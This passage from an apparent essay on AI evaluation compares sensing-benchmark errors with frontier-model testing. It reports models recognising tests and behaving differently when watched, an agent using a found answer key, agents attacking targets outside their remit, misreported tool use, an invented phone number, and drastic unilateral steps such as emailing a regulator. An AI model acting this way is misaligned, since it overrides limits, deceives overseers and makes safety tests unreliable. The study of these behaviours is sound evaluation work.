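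The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard harness by arguing that a common set-up without developers' own settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both standard and adapted scores because they serve different purposes. The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the adapted score is more relevant for judging danger, since an attacker has no reason to care whether the model or the harness produced the result. Overfitting is also unlikely to explain OpenAI's gains, because the company uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Testers could check any other harness for overfitting by trying it on a different benchmark.

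Attackers also face limits, which keep $E$ smaller than the view sometimes implies. Few criminals could run tens of thousands of agents at once. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits just to investigate what OpenAI's agents had done. Experts must carefully select good fine-tuning data for dangerous subjects, which is hard for a leading developer and harder for a small group working in secret. After its own fine-tuning tests, OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk.

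These limits protect much less against improvements that cost nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, which anyone with access to OpenAI's newer programming interface can use. If developers still control a model, they can respond to such a discovery by re-testing it and adding safeguards. They cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so their tests before release have to allow for harnesses that nobody has built yet.

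## Which errors from sensing recur in frontier model tests

Sensing researchers and testers of frontier models make several of the same errors, but an error that makes a sensing score too high can make a danger score too low. A sensing score is too high if it exceeds the accuracy a customer would get, and a danger score is too low if it understates what an attacker could do with the model. The table pairs the errors from the two fields, with an example of each.

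| Error in sensing | Counterpart in frontier tests | Sensing score | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage (Varga's re-tests) | Contamination (SWE-bench Verified) | Too high | Too high, if the attacker's problem is new |
| New receiver (Portner and colleagues) | New harness (ARC-AGI-3) | Too high | Usually too low |
| New people (Monjur and colleagues) | New users (the two novice trials) | Too high | Unsettled |
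| Closed set (Todt and colleagues) | Fixed task list (AISI's hacking tasks) | Too high | Unsettled |
| No calibration (Zhao and colleagues) | Weak elicitation (GPT-5.6 Sol's first harness) | Too low, if the operator can calibrate | Too low |

Much of the difference comes from who chooses the conditions. A sensing system usually performs worse when conditions differ from those in the laboratory, and a customer has to use it with the house and router they already have. An attacker can try several set-ups and keep the best.

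### Leakage and new equipment

Contamination, where test answers appear in the training data, undermines a dangerous capability score less than leakage between training and test recordings undermines a sensing model's accuracy score. An answer the model has memorised may still help an attacker, but memorised recordings from one house are no use to a sensing model in another.

Near-copies of test tasks are harder to deal with than exact copies. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. A developer's training tasks may therefore closely resemble the test tasks even if none is identical. Deleting duplicates doesn't fix this, just as removing overlapping windows doesn't stop a Wi-Fi classifier from relying on a familiar volunteer's habits.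 Varga could keep all of one person's data out of training, but outsiders can't easily do the equivalent for a frontier model because they don't know what it trained on.

The analogy between a new receiver and a new harness is weaker. After training, an ordinary classifier cannot find out that a receiver adjusts its gain differently, so it applies the patterns it has learned and outputs a label anyway. A language model with a command line can find out what went wrong and try something else, so an unfamiliar harness won't necessarily make it fail.

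Kapoor and colleagues' own experiment illustrates this. They asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting through its review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where some credentials were. It also invented a phone number for the reviewers. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. A single success can't show how often an agent would manage this, but no fixed classifier could have done it.

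Agents still do much better when someone tells them how the setting works. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. For most tasks, the agent had to find a published specialist model and work out how to run it. Across more than 18,000 runs, the study varied the instructions, the time limit, the size of the language model and two other factors. Information about the specialist model made the largest difference. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it.

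These were open models with at most 20 minutes per task, so stronger agents may depend less on instructions. About 54% of the variation in scores came from repeated runs of the same configuration, so a tester who runs each configuration once could mistake luck for the effect of a harness.

### Users, task lists and budgets

A new person can do little to help a sensing system that was trained on other people, but a new user of a language model can rephrase a question, upload a photograph or get better with practice. Whether a test overstates or understates the danger therefore depends on the user. Active Site's laboratory trial suggests that benchmarks can overstate the danger from beginners, and the computer-based trial suggests that tests on novices can understate the danger from skilled users.

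A fixed list of tasks, like a closed gallery of known faces, leaves out cases that occur in use. When a door camera gives the wrong name to a visitor who isn't in its gallery, someone may notice, but a task missing from the list produces no wrong answer to notice. The score is too high if the list omits the hardest stages of an attack, and too low if it omits a method that the model could use.

A task list can also become too easy. The longest of AISI's narrow hacking tasks takes a person 12 hours. Two models from earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded on the longest tasks nearly every time, so the test could no longer show their limit. A rank-1 score near 100% on CASIA-B likewise doesn't show a sensing model's limit.

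Elicitation in model testing is the closest match to calibration in sensing, since a low score may only mean that nobody made the effort to draw out the model's abilities or calibrate the sensor. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and that some tasks took up to 50 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on two simulated networks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing budget, with no plateau in the range tested.

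Elicitation is a bigger problem for dangerous capability tests than missing calibration is for sensing. A sensing model has to be calibrated on site, often with examples that are hard to get, such as a patient's falls, while an attacker can buy computing power anywhere. Calibrating for one living room also doesn't help in the house next door, but if one person publishes a better harness, everyone with access to the model can use it.

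### Success over many attempts

People who think dangerous capability tests overstate the risk and people who think they understate it also disagree about whether to use a model's average success rate or its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts looks weak on average, but it looks dangerous if an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

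Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 5\%$ and $k = 100$, this gives

$$1-0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

or 99.4%. On this calculation, an attacker willing to make 100 attempts is almost certain to succeed with a model that fails 19 times out of 20.

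However, a benchmark's 5% is an average over tasks, and the tasks may differ. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, therefore apply the formula to each task separately and average the results. If task $i$ has success rate $p_i$ and there are $m$ tasks, the expected share solved within $k$ attempts is

$$1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)^k$$

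If attempts succeed 25% of the time against 20% of targets and never against the other 80%, the average success rate is still $0.2 \times 0.25 = 5\%$. But an attacker who picks one target at random has an 80% chance of picking one they can't break into, however many times they try. The table compares this with the case in which every target has a 5% success rate.

| Attempts on one random target | Every target at 5% | 20% of targets at 25%, the rest never |
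|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 15.3% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 20.0% |

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the simple formula gives an upper limit when success rates vary between tasks and each attempt starts afresh. Extra attempts add little on easy tasks, which the model has usually solved already, and nothing on impossible ones.

### When the same failure repeats

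Domain shift can make errors cluster. If a Wi-Fi classifier mistakes squatting for clapping because a new receiver distorts the signal, it will probably make the same mistake on the next squat. Recording a hundred squats through the same receiver won't help much. Similarly, a company's network may have one defence that stops every attempt by a particular model.

To measure clustering, researchers can calculate the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks:

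$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average success rate. It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard and 1 if every task either always succeeds or always fails. In the invented example it is $0.01/0.0475 \approx 0.21$.

Real benchmarks show more clustering than that. Bay and Yearick found values between 0.41 and 0.61 in public records of older Llama 3 models, which had attempted each mathematics problem 10,000 times. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question from GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use, and found that a similar measure ranged from 0.30 to 0.77.

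High clustering doesn't mean that many tasks are impossible, though. One Llama model solved 27% of competition problems on a single attempt and 98% within 10,000, despite a $\rho$ of 0.48. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reports that a larger Llama model never solved 87 of 140 programming contest problems. How much repeated attempts help depends on how many tasks have a success rate at or near zero, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also shows. If there are many such tasks, an attacker may need at least four times as many attempts to halve the share that remains unsolved.

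Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports giving GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten very hard mathematics problems that it had not solved in 32 attempts. It solved none of them. Better models have since made the progress that more attempts did not, with Digital Applied (2026) reporting scores of about 87% and 88% for Claude Fable 5 on the two parts of a corrected version of FrontierMath. The correction changed 135 problems and removed twelve, so errors in the benchmark may explain some of GPT-5's failures.

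Switching to another current model may not help much either, at least with images. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found that all eight models failed the same 16% of items in all three runs. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found that on the median visual task that at least five models failed, 80% of the failing models did so for the same reason. These results show that different developers' models don't fail independently, although shared weaknesses in counting objects are little evidence of shared weaknesses in hacking.

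### Choosing targets and learning from failure

An attacker who will accept any target can avoid most of this clustering. In the invented example, a single attempt on each newly drawn target has a 5% chance of success. The table shows how the chance of at least one success depends on how the attacker spreads 100 attempts across targets.

| Targets | Attempts on each | Chance of at least one success |
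|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 87.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 99.4% |

A criminal gang looking for any company that will pay a ransom is in the bottom row, while a spy who needs documents from one ministry is in the top row. The model has the same average score in both cases, so the score cannot determine the risk unless we also know what the attacker wants.

The calculation also assumes that attempts do not build on one another. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that use feedback, such as repairing a program after reading its error messages. An agent that learns which approaches a network blocks may eventually break into a target that it would never have breached by starting over each time. For such an agent, even the simple formula can give too low an estimate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also shared what they had found.

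Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can tell which one worked. Bay and Yearick examined 500 mathematics problems that a very small model had attempted 256 times each. The model produced at least one right answer for 88% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only 45%. Someone without an answer key who chose the most common answer would therefore have missed many of the correct ones. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, while a novice with ten versions of a laboratory protocol might need weeks and a lot of material to find the one that works. The argument from many attempts is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology.

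### How many attempts a test needs

A tester who makes one attempt at each task will see a success rate of about 5% in both of the invented cases, no matter how many tasks there are. Two attempts at each task would distinguish the cases, because both attempts would succeed on $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$ of tasks in the first and $0.2 \times 0.25^2 = 1.25\%$ in the second. But some other mixtures of easy and hard tasks would give the same results over two attempts and different results over three.

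Singh and Singh prove that with $n$ attempts per task, a tester can estimate the success rate over up to $n$ attempts, but usually cannot determine it over more, even with unlimited tasks. They used four sets of records from Llama 3 models to calculate what 16 attempts per problem could establish about the failure rate after 1,000 attempts. Across the four sets, the highest failure rate that fitted the results was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per problem, the gap between the highest and lowest rates shrank to about 3% on the competition mathematics problems.

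This conflicts with the best way to measure an average. Mustahsan and colleagues show that a tester with a fixed budget should spread it over as many tasks as possible. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between attempts at the same task, four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of ten. But four attempts at a task provide little evidence of what an attacker could do with a hundred.

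Kazdan and colleagues forecast the results of many attempts from a short test by assuming that success rates across tasks follow a particular family of smooth curves. Their forecasts came closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem than earlier methods did. The assumption matters most for the tasks with the lowest success rates, which a short test reveals the least about. Such a forecast is useful for planning a longer test, but it is weak evidence that a model could not succeed after thousands of attempts.

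### The floor and the ceiling

Even the best current models can solve many more problems occasionally than they solve consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and they got at least one answer right in every group. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 86%.

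Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right with probability $0.97^4 \approx 0.89$. Kelly and colleagues also built each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the failure rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

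Kelly and colleagues call consistent success the floor and occasional success the ceiling. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed (the floor) is $p^k$, and the chance that at least one succeeds (the ceiling) is $1-(1-p)^k$. A service whose model is right 97% of the time has only about a 5% chance of handling 100 requests without an error. The operator needs to know the floor because customers experience the failures. A fall detector has to meet the same standard, because detecting one patient's fall does not help another patient whose fall it misses.

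An attacker can discard failed attempts, so a danger assessment needs to measure the best a model can do. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue for studying what agents can do under favourable conditions, because a task that is barely possible today may soon be routine. They also acknowledge that one success may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

The average still matters for harms that add up. If criminals send a million fraudulent messages and 1% of them work, they can expect 10,000 victims, regardless of how the successes cluster. The ceiling matters more when one success would be a catastrophe and the attacker can try again after failing. An attacker who would be caught after one failure has only one attempt, so the average is the better guide in that case.

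Evaluators have to judge safeguards by their worst performance, even when they should judge the model's capability by its best. *CIPHER* (2026), a test of whether models write secure cryptographic code, counts the share of programs with at least one vulnerability, because an attacker needs only one. The same reasoning applies to a filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests. If rewordings of a request succeed or fail independently, an attacker who tries 100 of them gets through at least once with probability $1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$.

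## Whether tests can predict how a model behaves in use

A gait recognition network processes a video the same way whether or not a researcher is scoring the result. A language model may respond differently during a test, because the text it receives often reveals the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is therefore a source of error that radio sensing does not have.

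How much evaluation awareness matters depends on the purpose of the test. A capability test shows whether a model can do something, such as break into a network, while a propensity test shows whether it tends to do it, for example by breaking into a network that its instructions put off limits. Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluation awareness mainly threatens propensity tests, because a success demonstrates a capability whether or not the model recognised the test. A failure is less conclusive, since models can underperform on purpose. Most of the evidence on evaluation awareness concerns propensity, so it is more relevant to how a released model will behave by itself than to what an attacker could do with it.

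### Signs that a model has recognised a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can use a second model to search that reasoning for remarks about being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

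These counts are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic also looked for recognition in a model's internal activity. Anthropic found signs of it in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of the items in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

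Another method is to ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange came from a test suite or a live product. They scored each transcript by the share of a model's answers that pointed to a test.

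The chance that a random test transcript scored higher than a random real one ranged from 0.76 (for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (for Claude Opus 4.6), compared with 0.5 for guessing. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest of that company's models was the best at telling the two apart.

Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound on awareness, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The benchmark also measures only whether a model can recognise a test. A model that can do this may seldom consider whether it is being tested, or may consider it and not change its behaviour.

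The identity of the model that wrote a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. Radio fingerprinting has a similar problem when a network that should identify the transmitter responds to the room's effect on the signal instead. All the judges rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, so a study that takes its real conversations from a different mix of models could rank the judges differently. Using a fixed set of questions, rather than questions chosen for each model, also lowered some models' results by up to 0.08.

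### Cues from the task and cues from the environment

A model may suspect a test because the request is unusual or because the environment looks fake. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They took recordings of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary work, then ran the same tasks in a simulation where another model played the user and produced the computer's responses. Because the tasks matched, the models could only use the environment to tell the simulation from the recordings.

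The models were poor at telling the simulation from the recordings. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, identified the simulation in 62% of pairs, and most did worse than guessing. Souly and colleagues also used the simulation to give models opportunities to sabotage AI safety research. The models distinguished those scenarios from the recordings much more reliably, and often gave the high stakes of the task as their reason.

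Better simulation can't remove such cues, but Souly and colleagues argue that they may do little harm. If a model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide. This argument depends on the real situation looking as suspicious as the test. A model asked to help with safety research at a real company might have months of ordinary work in its records and far less reason to be suspicious.

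Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They acknowledge that they could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

Newer models are harder to fool. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated audit and one from a real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. To make the audits more realistic, the researchers then had the simulator draft several versions of each message, revise them using feedback from the model under test, and send the version that this model judged most realistic.

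| Model | Audit chosen as more realistic, ordinary simulation | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Refinement helped every time, but all four models still identified most of the audits. The real transcripts were ordinary chats, so the models could recognize an audit by its task as well as its environment. These results therefore don't show how convincing the environment had become.

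Models also behaved differently in more realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when the simulator stated the harm openly, but it went along with more of them when they were part of routine work. GPT-5.5's behaviour was less worrying than in the cruder audits. Much of its misconduct there had been drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, which it took when it had evidence of wrongdoing and could not reach anyone in charge. The realistic audits never created that situation. If the realistic audits are the better guide to behaviour in use, the cruder ones made GPT-5.5 look worse than it was and Sonnet 4.6 look better.

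### Which way recognition biases a result

A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Recognising a test can also raise a model's capability score. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 identified BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, from the style of its questions, then found the answer key and used it.

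The evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' reasoning and found that removing thoughts about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour, while adding them led to less. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a similar experiment on open-weight models where the effect was small at most, and another where its size and direction varied between models.

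In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a test and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and more obviously dangerous tasks may have prompted both the mentions of a test and the safer behavior. In one episode, the model's reasoning included a suspicion that it was being tested and the idea that refusing might be right, but it still carried out the instruction.

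Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how hard such results can be to interpret. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and planted a vulnerable service nearby that was not part of the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the service in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. AISI also gave Astra difficult hacking tasks, in a simulation that appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

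Astra stayed within bounds every time in one test but went out of bounds in 12% of runs in AISI's. The tests differed in several ways, but one possible explanation is that Astra's reasoning in AISI's test often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the 12% figure overstates the danger. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds. A model that makes this mistake could do real damage.

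Vishwarupe and colleagues define a measure of the problem. Let $P_{\text{test}}$ be how often a model misbehaves in conditions that resemble a test, and $P_{\text{use}}$ how often it misbehaves when given the same tasks in conditions that resemble ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

$$D = P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{use}}$$

In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer concludes that the rate in use is below a limit of 10%. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, then $D = -0.20$ and

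$$P_{\text{use}} = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25$$

The model is well over the limit. Running the same test a thousand more times would not reveal this, because it would only make the 5% estimate more precise. The value of $D$ can overturn the claim that the model *seldom* schemes, but not the claim that it *can* scheme.

Evaluators rarely know $D$, and some have refused to draw a conclusion without it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model for misalignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often. Another model, Astra, falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one scenario. Apollo Research did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra either way, given the model's awareness of being tested and the three-day testing period.

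### Replaying old conversations with a new model

One way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from examples of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this.

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
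2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The researchers fix the instructions for an automatic grader and use it to count each kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are their predictions.
5. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

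The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The predictions for GPT-5.4 were blind. The researchers improved the simulation after the model's release, but finalised the predictions before anyone on the team had looked at the results from real use. They made the predictions for the earlier models in retrospect.

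Predicted and actual rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is perfect). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
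| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Five of these six predictions were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search.

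The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others. Anyone who knew roughly how common each kind had been could achieve a high correlation. Williams and colleagues therefore compared their predictions with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer on 11 of the 20 kinds, but it was no better overall. It came closer on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell before release which rates will change that much.

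### Against ordinary tests

OpenAI's usual safety tests consist of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and the usual tests predicted whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new model. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual tests in 7 (54%). When smaller changes were included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

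Three of the ordinary tests' six misses concerned extremism. In that category, the tests found no violations by any model and so predicted no change, but the real rate rose or fell each time. A test can be too easy in one category even when its prompts are generally hard.

The ordinary tests were no better at predicting how common each behaviour would be. When the researchers used data from earlier releases to convert the tests' results into expected rates, the simulation was still closer to the actual rate for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content. They corrected an error in this comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory.

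The replayed conversations also looked much more like real use than the ordinary tests did. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in a test of its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the ordinary alignment tests. On all three of the study's measures of awareness, the rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

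To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused the largest errors, and with a perfect one the biggest miss would have been by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves users, and they have since fixed it. Portner and colleagues' Wi-Fi classifier likewise failed when only the receiver changed.

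Outsiders can use the method, but less accurately, because they have no access to recent private conversations. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data. Predictions made with WildChat were still right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

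### From chats to agents

An agent's next step depends on files, websites and programs that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate the tools' responses. To make these realistic, it gives the simulating model the results from the original task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some online services. A judge mistook the simulations for real responses in 11.6% of comparisons when the model had none of this help and in 49.5% when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the difference.

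OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The difference is too large to be due to chance. But both counts come from the simulation, so they don't measure how often Astra would misbehave in use.

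The simulation was also less convincing this time, passing for real in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. A mixture of other models produced the original conversations, however, and Astra may simply mention tests more often. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness shown in the reasoning explains Astra's better conduct, but it can't rule out that Astra recognized tests without mentioning them.

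The results also depend on the measure. When OpenAI counted any reasoning about grading or monitoring, the rates in simulated and real traffic were almost identical. The close match for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats is encouraging, but developers can't assume it will hold for stronger models working as agents.

### Long, messy tasks with few runs

Replaying conversations shows how often a model does something, but open-world evaluation is better suited to finding out what a model can do at all. Kapoor and colleagues use the term for tests in which an agent spends days on a messy real-world task, such as publishing an iPhone app, which their agent did. Researchers run the task only once or a few times, step in when something irrelevant blocks the agent, and read its logs closely instead of reducing the result to a score.

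Some researchers argue that benchmarks can overstate what models can do because developers train on similar tasks and the tests are tidier than real work. Optimising for a benchmark can also make a model less useful. For example, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will score higher on multiple-choice medical questions, but guessing is dangerous when a doctor relies on the answer.

Benchmarks can also understate what models can do. An agent may fail because a website blocks it with a puzzle meant to keep out bots or limits how often it can send requests. A person could remove such an obstacle in a minute, but not in each of hundreds of test runs. Cost also limits testing. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. Few testers could afford to repeat that hundreds of times.

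The logs from the app experiment include details that a pass mark would have left out. Without help, the agent found a cheaper way to check on Apple's review, which cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so a test that counted only approvals would have recorded a complete success.

Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they were testing it, partly because hiding a test is increasingly impractical. They also told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which they suspect encouraged it to invent a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The capability result still holds, but the agent's honesty in the test may be a poor predictor of its honesty elsewhere.

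Open-world evaluation is less precise. It uses few runs, and two attempts by the same agent can differ more than attempts by different agents, so the method is unsuitable for ranking models. Repeating a test a year later may not give a fair comparison either, since the agent might find a description of the first attempt online. It can also be hard to decide how much credit belongs to the people who helped.

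### Misuse that ordinary traffic does not contain

Neither method can measure rare, severe misuse. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of a million is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{10^6} \approx 0.095$$

or less than 10%. Finding nothing in a million replies is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about three per million. For a service that writes a billion replies a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day.

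Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of all conversations and the model fails in a share $r_g$ of that group, the overall rate is

$$r = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 concerns dangerous pathogens, and the model gives harmful help in 2% of those. It then gives such help in two of every 10 million conversations overall. A random sample of a million conversations would probably contain no such failures, whereas a sample of 1,000 conversations about dangerous pathogens would contain about 20.

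This works only if the old conversations include the kind of request that matters. People have little reason to keep asking a model for help it can't give, so conversations with a weaker model may contain few serious attempts at something that only its successor can do. An attack may also develop over many messages, but the chat simulation regenerates only one reply at a time. For that simulation, OpenAI left out requests that programmers sent directly to the models, temporary chats, and chats from users who had not allowed the company to use their data, and someone planning an attack might well prefer one of these options.

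An open-world evaluation can't fill the gap, because it would have to involve a real attack. Evaluators are left with simulated networks, randomised trials and other purpose-built tests, which are easy to recognise as tests because their tasks are unusual.

The greatest strength of simulated deployment is that OpenAI can check its predictions after release, because hateful replies and false claims about tools are common enough to count within a few weeks. There is no comparable record for checking forecasts of a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, and a developer can't release a dangerous model to obtain one.

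## How evaluation results could be reported and used in release decisions

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can check whether their tests of its hacking or weapons capabilities measured the danger accurately. People who think these tests overstate the danger want trials with real users and realistic conditions before a company accepts a burdensome restriction. Others think the tests understate it, and want stronger elicitation, a safety margin below the danger threshold, and repeated tests after release in case someone publishes a better harness.

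Both sets of demands are hard to apply. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's laboratory trial, so a developer who waited for such a trial every time would be judging old models. A margin is quicker to apply, but its size is arbitrary without some estimate of how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The cost of each mistake

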